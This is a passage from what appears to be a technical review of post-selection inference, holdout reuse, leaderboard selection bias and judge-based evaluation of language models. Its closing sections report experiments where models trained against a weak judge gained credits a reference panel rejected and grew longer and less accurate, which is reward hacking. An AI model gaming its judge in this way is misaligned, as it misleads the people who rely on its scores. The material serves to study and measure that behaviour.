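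Conditional inference requires the interval to be right 95% of the time among the repeats in which this particular candidate won. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, summarize the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They illustrate it with researchers who measure many effects, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those that come out above 1 or below −1. The usual cut-off of 1.96 gives false alarms for 5% of truly zero effects when all are tested, but for 16% of the zero effects that these researchers test. A cut-off of 2.41 restores the 5% rate.

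Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals after choosing variables with the lasso, a widely used method. The lasso fits a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and the analyst keeps the variables whose coefficients are not zero. Lee and colleagues showed that the lasso selects a given set of variables, with given signs on their coefficients, exactly when the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Given those inequalities, an estimate that would normally follow a bell curve follows one with its ends cut off. The analyst can calculate the cut-off points and base the interval on the shortened curve.

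### A naive and a conditional interval for the same checkpoint

Picking the highest score is a simpler case than the lasso because the only inequality is that the winner scored higher than the runner-up. Suppose the best of the 20 checkpoints scores 92.5% and the runner-up 91.9%, a typical result when all 20 are truly 90% safe. For simplicity, suppose also that the errors are independent and normal, with a standard error of 1.34 points.

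The naive interval is 92.5% ± 2.6 percentage points, or 89.9% to 95.1%. It is calculated as if the winning score were an ordinary measurement, in which case a checkpoint that is truly 90% safe would score 92.5% or more only 3% of the time.

But we would be looking at this checkpoint only if it had beaten 91.9%. The relevant probability is therefore

P(Y ≥ 92.5 | Y > 91.9) = [1 − Φ((92.5 − μ) / 1.34)] / [1 − Φ((91.9 − μ) / 1.34)]

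where μ is the checkpoint's true rate and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. If μ is 90%, the probability is 0.031 / 0.078, or about 40%. Once the checkpoint has won, its high score is no longer surprising.

The conditional 95% interval contains every value of μ for which this probability lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. Here it runs from 81.3% to 94.9%. The probability is 50% when μ is 90.8%, so 90.8% is a corrected estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

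The conditional interval depends heavily on the runner-up's score, unlike the other two:

| 95% interval for a winner that scores 92.5% | Runner-up at 91.9% | Runner-up at 88.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 89.9% to 95.1% | 89.9% to 95.1% |
| Simultaneous, 20 checkpoints | 88.4% to 96.6% | 88.4% to 96.6% |
| Conditional | 81.3% to 94.9% | 89.8% to 95.1% |

With a four-point lead, the winner would almost certainly have won anyway, so the correction changes very little. With a lead of 0.6 points, most of the information in the score was used to pick the winner, and what remains is compatible with a wide range of true rates. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind can be infinitely wide on average. This is a serious drawback for checkpoints, which often have similar scores.

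Lee and colleagues found the more favorable pattern in a diabetes study where the lasso had selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as the naive ones, while the simultaneous intervals were 1.36 times as wide. One blood measurement was significant in the naive analysis but not under any valid method they tried.

Conditional inference is also limited in practice because the analyst must be able to write down the selection rule. Choosing the highest score is easy to express as an inequality, but it is hard to do the same for a choice made by looking at the top five, reading some transcripts and picking the one that seemed least evasive.

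### Inference on winners

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) studies selecting the best option from a list, which is similar to a developer choosing among checkpoints. One example is JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Twelve sites had small and statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135, with a standard error of $1,315.

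Luck in the selection could not explain the failure at the new sites, although it looks like a winner's curse. In simulations based on the trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and that its 95% interval contained the true value only about 80% of the time. But their corrections barely changed the results from the real data, presumably because San Jose was so far ahead. Something about the program, the participants or the local job market must have been different at the new sites.

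Their second example shows how much the choice of method can matter. In each of 50 US areas, they picked the neighborhoods that seemed to offer poor children the best prospects, then estimated how much better these were than the neighborhoods where families with housing vouchers already lived. The uncorrected estimates averaged 12.3 percentile points of adult income, with intervals 1.1 points wide. Conditional estimates averaged 8.2 points, but their intervals were 21.5 points wide, too wide to be of much use.

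The hybrid method that Andrews and colleagues propose gave an average of 10.3 points and intervals 3.6 points wide. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the analyst first computes a cautious simultaneous interval, then does the conditional calculation while considering only values inside it. The simultaneous interval limits how wide the final interval can become when the race is close.

The hybrid gives up the conditional guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid is right 95% of the time only on average over possible winners. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that it uses part of its allowed error on the simultaneous step, so it never quite matches the ordinary interval, even when the winner is obvious.

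Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default, while Neufeld and colleagues think conditional coverage should be the usual goal, because people act on the option that won. Their argument seems stronger for a safety report, since the developer will release one particular checkpoint and its users gain nothing from a method that is right only on average across checkpoints. But Neufeld and colleagues accept that requiring conditional coverage sometimes makes estimates too imprecise to be useful.

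Some analysts prefer a Bayesian correction, which pulls extreme scores toward the group average. It works if the assumed distribution of true values is right. In the neighborhood simulations, intervals from a common version of this method contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

### Splitting the data

Data splitting, the remedy used in brain imaging, avoids most of these difficulties by selecting on one part of the data and testing on another. The ordinary confidence interval is then valid for the selected checkpoint, even if the developer chose it informally, without a rule that could be described mathematically.

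Splitting the data leaves less for each step. If the developer splits the 500 prompts in half, the standard error of the final score rises from 1.34 to 1.90 points, and the interval becomes √2 times as wide. The choice also gets worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, using half of the data to select the site reduced the selected site's average true benefit by more than 25%.

AI developers can often avoid this trade-off. A second job-training trial takes years, but a developer can usually write or generate another 500 prompts and have the judge grade the responses within a day. The developer can then use all the original prompts to choose and an equally large new set to measure. This gives the conditional guarantee with an interval of ordinary width, so fresh prompts should be the first choice when available. They need to be independent of the old ones, because if they are paraphrases, some of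 the same luck will carry over.

When fresh prompts are scarce, as with a small collection of expert-written attacks, the result may depend on how the developer split them. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) average over many splits of a separate evaluation set. They use one part of each split to weight the candidates on a fixed shortlist and the other part to measure the weighted result.

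The method has an important limitation for evaluating a single checkpoint. The theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, instead of giving all the weight to the top scorer. With the setting used in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 92.5% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 87.5%. The resulting estimate is valid for a rule that picks almost at random from the shortlist, but it may differ considerably from the performance of the candidate that the developer releases.

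Splitting also wastes information. The first 250 prompts reveal more than which checkpoint won, but the final estimate ignores all of it. Fithian and colleagues call their solution data carving. The analyst selects using the first part, then estimates from all the data, conditional on the outcome of the selection. Their reasoning treats the data as arriving in two stages, with the analyst first learning only which option won and then learning everything else. The amount of information left for the second stage is

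leftover information = all the information − information used up by the selection

Splitting discards the entire first part of the data after selection, while carving discards only the information used for selection. Fithian and colleagues prove that carving is more powerful. However, it requires a special calculation for each selection rule, and Neufeld and colleagues say general software is not readily available.

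### Thinning and fission

Splitting the data requires several observations of each candidate. An outsider who has only a table of 20 scores, one per checkpoint, can't split it usefully, because each checkpoint would have a score in one half and no data in the other.

Data thinning gets around this by dividing each score into two parts. Suppose a score Y is normal with mean μ and a known variance σ². The analyst draws a random number ζ with mean zero and variance σ²/4, and computes

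selection part = Y/2 + ζ
estimation part = Y/2 − ζ

Both parts have mean μ/2. Their covariance is σ²/4 − σ²/4 = 0, which for normal variables means they are independent. The analyst can pick the winner using the selection parts, then double the winner's estimation part to get an unbiased estimate of μ. The standard error is √2 times the original, the same as for an even split of the prompts. Changing the proportions gives one step more information and the other less.

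Thinning also works for several other distributions, including those for counts of successes. For a checkpoint that gave 460 safe responses out of 500, it amounts to randomly dividing the 500 verdicts into two groups, which is data splitting. A developer who has the individual verdicts therefore gains little from thinning.

The independence depends on assumptions that the analyst may not be able to check. For example, if all the checkpoints answered the same prompts, their errors are correlated, and the added random numbers must be correlated in the same way. Neufeld and colleagues tested several methods on gene activity in 1,000 blood cells of a single type, where few real differences should exist. Thinning produced fewer false alarms than the naive analysis but still too many, probably because the data did not follow the assumed distributions.

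Data fission is a more general version of thinning that allows the two parts to be dependent. The analyst selects using the first part, then analyzes the second using its distribution given the first. Fission can handle single yes-or-no verdicts, which are impossible to thin. One way is to flip each verdict at random with a known probability, choose a checkpoint using the flipped verdicts, and account for the flipping when analyzing the original ones. However, the calculations can be very difficult, standard software doesn't do them, and the analyst has less control over how information is divided between selection and analysis.

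Adding noise can help conditional inference too. If the analyst selects candidates using slightly noisy scores, then computes intervals from the full data, conditional on that selection, the intervals no longer become extremely wide when the candidates' scores are close. Neufeld and colleagues report that a very small amount of noise makes a large difference. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, which selects almost as well as taking the top scores and gives shorter intervals than earlier approaches. One use they list is estimating the abilities of top-ranked models on leaderboards. The analyst has to add the noise before choosing, so the method can't be applied to a choice already made from the exact scores.

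### What all the corrections assume

All these methods assume that each observation measures the right quantity, apart from noise. The true value μ in the formulas is the average that the scores would approach with unlimited data. Berk and colleagues acknowledge this in their own setting. Their intervals remain valid even when the regression model is wrong, because they define the target as the model's best fit, not as the real cause of the outcome.

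When a judge provides the scores, μ is the share of responses that the judge passes. In the three-part formula for a reported score, this combines two of the parts:

μ = true quality + stable judge error

Selection methods deal with the third part, sampling noise. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the responses from each of the 20 checkpoints, but only 84% are actually safe. The highest-scoring checkpoint gets 92.5% by luck, so its reported score is 8.5 points too high. The developer then tests it on 50,000 fresh prompts and gets 90%, with an interval from 89.7% to 90.3%. The new test removes the 2.5 points that came from selection but leaves the 6 points of judge error.

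Selection can also increase the stable error. Suppose all 20 checkpoints are truly 90% safe and the developer uses enough prompts to eliminate sampling noise. The judge is right on average, but it overrates some checkpoints and underrates others because they write differently. These errors have a standard deviation of 1.34 points, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will again score about 92.5%. This time it will also score about 92.5% on fresh prompts, and all the methods in this section will produce that figure, because nothing in the judge's scores distinguishes this checkpoint from one that is truly 92.5% safe.

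## Repeated use of one test set in theory and in practice

In the examples so far, all 20 checkpoints existed before the developer scored any of them. More often, a developer scores one version of a model, changes something in response, and scores the next version on the same prompts. The test set then influences which versions the developer makes as well as which one they choose. In theory, this can inflate a score far more than choosing from a fixed list. Studies of real benchmarks have found much less inflation than the theory allows, but most of those benchmarks had answer keys instead of judges.

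### How information leaks from a test set

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that nobody used the test set to build the model. Every score gives the developer a little information about the particular examples in the set, and acting on the score builds some of that information into the next version.

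Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly these small pieces of information add up. They generated 20,000 imaginary cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen as if by coin flip, so no classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time. They used half the cases for training and kept the other half back for testing, as a holdout set.

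Their simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier that added 500 of these variables together, with the signs adjusted, was right over 63% of the time on the holdout set.

A short calculation explains the 63%. About one variable in 20 passes both checks by luck. Each of these alone predicts the holdout labels correctly only about 50.6% of the time, but in the holdout set they are all shifted slightly toward the correct label. The shift is about 0.015 standard deviations per variable, so the sum of 500 variables is shifted by 7.6, while its standard deviation is √500 = 22.4. The sum therefore falls on the correct side with probability Φ(7.6 / 22.4), or 63%.

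By comparison, the best of 10,000 worthless classifiers fixed in advance would score only about 52% on this holdout set. The analyst also ran 10,000 checks on it, but then combined the answers. More generally, according to *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018), the number of tests a holdout set of n examples can support grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but only linearly if earlier answers influence later tests.

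### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the training set freely but learns about the holdout set only through the algorithm's answers. A query is any function φ that gives each example a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 if a classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and the algorithm handles each query as follows:

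1. Calculate the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the gap between the two averages with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the training average. This costs nothing.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus fresh noise, and subtract 1 from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

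Suppose T is 4 percentage points. If a classifier gets 90% on the training set and 88% on the holdout set, the analyst will usually see 90%. If the holdout score is 80% instead, the analyst might see 80.3%, and the budget falls by one.

In the first case, the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. The noise further protects the holdout set by making it hard to work out how any single example affected an answer. Under this property, called differential privacy, replacing one example barely changes the probability of any answer, so the analyst can do little to fit a model to the holdout set's peculiarities.

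The guarantee concerns up to m queries. Let aᵢ be the answer to query i, and P[φᵢ] the average score over the whole population from which the examples came. Let Zᵢ count the queries so far whose training average was wrong by more than τ/2, where τ is the error that the operator will tolerate. If T is 3τ/4, σ is suitably small and the holdout set is large enough, then

P(for some i, Zᵢ < B and |aᵢ − P[φᵢ]| ≥ τ) ≤ β

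In words, there is a probability of at least 1 − β that every answer is within τ of the truth until B queries have overfitted the training set. The analyst may choose each query after seeing all the earlier answers. The number of holdout examples needed is of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of queries, m, enters only through the logarithm ln(m/β). With β at 5%, going from a thousand queries to a million multiplies that term by 1.7. The budget B is a much tighter constraint, because it has to stay below roughly the square of the number of examples.

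The proven version needs too much data for most practical uses. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, an error of 10 percentage points and β at 5%, the theorem's exact formula requires about 17 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these settings for direct use. Their experiment used much less noise and only 10,000 examples, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the variables carried information. The method therefore seems to work with much looser settings than the proof requires, but without the proof's guarantee.

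The budget is a problem for analysts who test many ideas. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that many of these ideas will overfit the training data, and each one that does uses up some of the budget. They suggest revealing only whether a hypothesis passes or fails on the holdout set. The analyst can then test exponentially many false hypotheses, as long as they stop after a few hypotheses have passed. Measuring how well the chosen hypothesis performs requires another holdout set.

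Blum and Hardt's Ladder (2015) applies a similar idea to competitions. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. A team that makes small random changes therefore learns very little from most submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) tested variants of the Ladder and full disclosure of scores against an attack like the one on the random variables. Full disclosure led to strong overfitting when the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, but only moderate overfitting on random splits of the real data.

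### What happened on real benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, so there was good reason to expect that the classifiers' scores overstated their accuracy on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested this by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. For a broad range of models, accuracy was 4% to 10% lower on the new images than on the original test set.

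Scores fell less for newer models than for older ones. If repeated use of the old test set had caused the fall, newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had seen more results. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a follow-up on the much larger ImageNet collection, found the same pattern. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. The more likely cause of the lower scores is that the new images differed slightly from the old ones, despite the effort to match them.

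Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Teams see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. Both parts come from the same source, so a difference in the images or records can't explain a drop in score between them. A study of about a hundred competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). The public ranking also predicted the hidden one very well, even though thousands of teams may enter the same contest, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

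There are several possible explanations. One, given in the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that similar models leave less room for luck, as with checkpoints tested on the same prompts. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) mentions a theoretical result that overfitting through reuse is harder when a test has many possible labels. A large test set also helps. On 10,000 images, the measured accuracy of a 95% accurate classifier has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, so real improvements can easily outweigh luck. And researchers are usually trying to build a better classifier, unlike the analyst in the random-number experiment, whose method could only pick up noise.

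More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of deliberately tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. From each batch of 30 training settings, they compared the model that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but often by less than the variation from other sources of randomness, such as how they split the data. The rankings of model types barely changed when they tuned every type in the same way. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data was still unfair.

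These results are reassuring about choosing from a list, but they aren't evidence about the leak that worried Dwork and colleagues. Fregonara and colleagues drew their 30 settings at random, so no score influenced the next attempt.

### Selection among language models

Language models allow a new kind of tuning, in which software searches for better prompts by trying them on benchmark questions. SIREN, the repeated-split method of Zhang and colleagues from the previous section, works only on a frozen shortlist, so the search must finish before SIREN begins. The search also can't use any of the questions set aside for the final report.

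The test of SIREN used ten splits of the math and law questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 models, two search methods and four search budgets. Across the resulting 176 combinations, the best candidate's score was on average 1.85 percentage points above the reference value. SIREN's average error was 0.24 points.

Most of that gap isn't due to the winner's curse. The reference value describes SIREN's rule, which picks almost at random from the shortlist, and the best candidate really is better than a random one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the performance it was meant to estimate, the best candidate's score was only 0.22 points too high, about as accurate as SIREN. The 0.22 figure is the relevant one for a developer who will release the winner. The error could be much larger if the candidates were closer in quality. In a simulation with 50 equally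 good candidates and 500 questions, the winning score was 4.29 points too high.

Public leaderboards compare far more models, often with smaller gaps between them. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck contributes to the top score by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark and ranking the models on it. Each time, they record how far the winner's score on the smaller set exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average these differences and scale them down to match the full number of tasks.

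Xu and colleagues' corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 benchmarks, and exceeded one point on seven. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software problems, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues also checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Correcting the top score reduced its average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

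The correction needs results for every candidate, which outsiders rarely have. Meta, for example, privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on one leaderboard before a release. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants a developer could have chosen from before its published lead would stop being statistically significant. The top model's lead in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard would remain significant if the developer had picked the model from up to 17 variants, assuming a correlation of at least 0.56 between the scores of every pair. With 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

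Hidden selection hardly matters for most models on that leaderboard because their leads were never statistically significant. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model was better than the next model below it from another developer, and 391 lacked statistical support before any correction for selection.

Both methods assume a fixed set of candidates. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude variants that a developer builds in response to benchmark results, and Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended search to future work. The corrections above therefore account for the luck in choosing among existing models, but may miss much of what a model gained if its developer adjusted it to the benchmark over many rounds.

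### When reuse makes an update harder to approve

Selection can also bias a result in the safe direction. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026), Chen and Li consider a developer who picks the best of several checkpoints, trains it further, and wants to know whether the new version is better. The measured gain is

gain = new version's score − old version's score

The old version won partly by luck, so its score on the selection questions is probably too high. Subtracting it from the new version's score makes the measured gain too small, unless the new version has inherited most of the same luck. Reusing the questions therefore tends to hide real improvements rather than create false ones.

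Reusing a test set also saves money, because the developer already has answers from the old version of the model. With 256 saved answers, 256 new evaluations provide 256 comparisons between the two versions. On fresh questions, the developer would have to run both versions, so 256 evaluations would provide only 128 comparisons.

Chen and Li base the decision on the questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly. If the update corrects 15 answers and breaks 5, they calculate how often 20 coin flips would give at least 15 heads, which is 2.1% of the time. They approve the update if this figure is 5% or less. They prove that the chance of approving an update that is no better than the old version is at most 5%, whichever checkpoint was selected. The proof holds even if the checkpoints make similar mistakes, but only if the developer settles the training data and procedure for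 every possible update before seeing the selection scores.

In two experiments with planned mixtures of good and bad updates, this test gave accuracy 1.92 and 16.80 points higher than accepting every update. Neither experiment showed that it was more accurate than a test on fresh questions that used the same resources.

The protection doesn't cover errors in a reused judge. If the developer trains the new version against that judge, stable judge error inflates the new version's score and therefore the measured gain. In the invented example with 1,000 responses, this error added 5 percentage points. The proof could still hold, but it would show only that the judge passes more of the new version's responses.

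### How far the reassuring results apply to judges

The field results are fairly reassuring for a developer who uses a judge only to choose among finished checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run tend to make similar mistakes, and the measured effects of selection were mostly a few percentage points or less. But safety tests lack some of the protection that image benchmarks had, because they often contain hundreds of prompts instead of tens of thousands, and a safe-or-unsafe verdict has only two possible labels.

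Safety reports also need accurate rates, not just a correct ranking of models. The ImageNet models kept almost the same order on the new images, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, according to Fregonara and colleagues' summary. That drop hardly matters to someone choosing the best classifier. But if a developer reports that under 1% of responses are unsafe, a similar shift would make the claim false.

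The more serious difference is that a judge's verdicts replace the answer key. On ImageNet or MMLU-Pro, a model that does better on new questions has usually learned to give more correct answers, but with a judge it may have adapted to the judge's repeated mistakes. Thresholdout wouldn't detect this, because it protects only the estimate of how many responses the judge would pass in the whole population.

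Reinforcement learning also takes far more information from a judge than a competitor takes from a leaderboard. A score out of 10,000 has 10,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 13 bits of information, and a team that makes 100 submissions receives at most about 1,300 bits. In the training run described at the start, with 2,048 graded responses per step, pass-or-fail verdicts could supply up to 2,048 bits per step. A thousand steps would produce about two million verdicts. Many of these would be predictable, so the useful information would be less than two million bits. But each verdict is attached to a particular response, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the model directly, whereas Kaggle teams had to guess which of their changes had helped.

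The benchmark studies found little harm from people looking at a few hundred or a few thousand overall scores. This is weak evidence about large-scale training, which optimizes a model against the judge's individual verdicts.

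## Experiments that train on one judge and grade with another

Several research groups have tested what happens when training optimizes a model against a judge's individual verdicts. They train a model on one judge's scores and save checkpoints during training. That judge and a reference judge, which has no influence on the training, then grade the same responses, and the researchers track the gap between the two scores. Their papers often call the training judge's score the "proxy" score and the reference judge's score the "gold" score.

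Both judges grade the same responses, so chance in the choice of prompts affects their scores in much the same way. If the gap between the scores grows more than slightly during training, the cause is almost certainly a change in the errors the judges make on the model's responses.

### Reference scores against distance from the starting model

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough preference labels from people would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of these picks and served as training judges. In this artificial setting the large reward model is right by definition, so the gap between its scores and a training judge's scores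 is the training judge's error.

Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimized. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the starting model's, and is zero if the two models are identical. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in reference score over the starting model follows

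best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the reference score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, while the training judge's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

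In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 150 responses, for example, the gain would reach zero only at the best of about 26 million. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting model, because each update begins where the last one ended. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

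The reference score peaked higher when the training judge was larger or had more training data. Judges of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger model gained less from training against the judge than a smaller one, but the gap between the training judge's score and the reference score was almost the same. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't improve the reference score at any given distance from that model. It worked like stopping the training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

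Noise in the training judge's scores can't explain why the reference score eventually falls. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing responses with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected gain in quality = gain in judge's score × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real fraction can be small but never negative, so with this kind of noise true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is stable judge error, and it grows because the model moves toward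 responses the judge overrates.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data used to train the judge, for which the 2022 paper gave no formula. They don't dispute the original curve, and their theory explains its early rise in proportion to √KL. If quality varies between responses with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

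where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the others, so no method can do better than pick the best of the relevant ones. The best of many random draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

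This ceiling levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the data, not the behavior of a flawed judge. It suggests setting K at about log(pM), since a larger K adds risk without raising the ceiling. It also implies sharply diminishing returns from more labels, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a reference judge of 70 billion parameters and training judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest judge, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reference score, compared with 80.3% for √M. log M explained 99.0%, and only the results from the larger training judges distinguished it from √log M. They optimized by choosing or reweighting responses that a fixed model had already written, so the formula still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning and with human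 preferences.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel of three

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics, which give a separate verdict on every criterion. A single score for each response wouldn't show which of the judge's mistakes the model had exploited. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

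The reference was a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every judge received the same rubrics and grading instructions, so a gap between the training judge and the panel can't come from the rubric. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in each field.

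At intervals of 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge now counted as met but had not counted as met at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a weight of 130, the rate is 65%. A credit that only two of the three judges reject doesn't count as rejected, which makes the measure conservative.

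| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
| Exploitation rate in medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | stays at 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate in science | rises from 63% to 75% | stays at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of what the model had most recently "learned" was something no panel judge could find in its responses. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with rates that also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

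The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the total gain was false. It can also rise when real improvements become rarer, even if the number of false credits stays the same. Training with the weak judge did improve the model by the panel's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36. A developer who had only the weak judge's score would have missed the decline, because that score was still rising at the end.

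Most of the false credits fell into a few simple categories. In about a third, a criterion had several parts and the training judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In another third, the judge inferred something the response never stated, or credited a claim that lacked the required explanation. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

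The strong judge's results are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using a measure that averages how well a judge identifies met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong judge scored 80 and the weak judge scored 75 or 76. The strong judge was as accurate as the panel members by this test, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when it rejects a criterion that the strong judge marked as met. The experts had graded responses from older GPT-4 models, which had not adapted to any of these judges.

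HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provided a further check. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but these figures give about 20%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. These results support what the panel's scores showed about when real improvement stopped. The check isn't fully independent, because another language model, GPT-4.1, applied the physicians' rubrics.

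Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those responses with and without it. The two probabilities should converge as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the strong judge, they kept converging until the end of training, but with the weak judge, they stopped partway through. In every run, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so it's unclear how much the turning points would vary between repeats.

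### When the rubric is the problem

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward worse responses if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from before and after the medical training run that used the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the responses from after training on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred those from before training on 78% when they didn't.

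The panel also rated the responses on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Overall quality fell by 1.0. The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims had risen.

The rubrics seem to have encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A model can meet many of the inclusion criteria just by writing more. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as likely but unproven, since they didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

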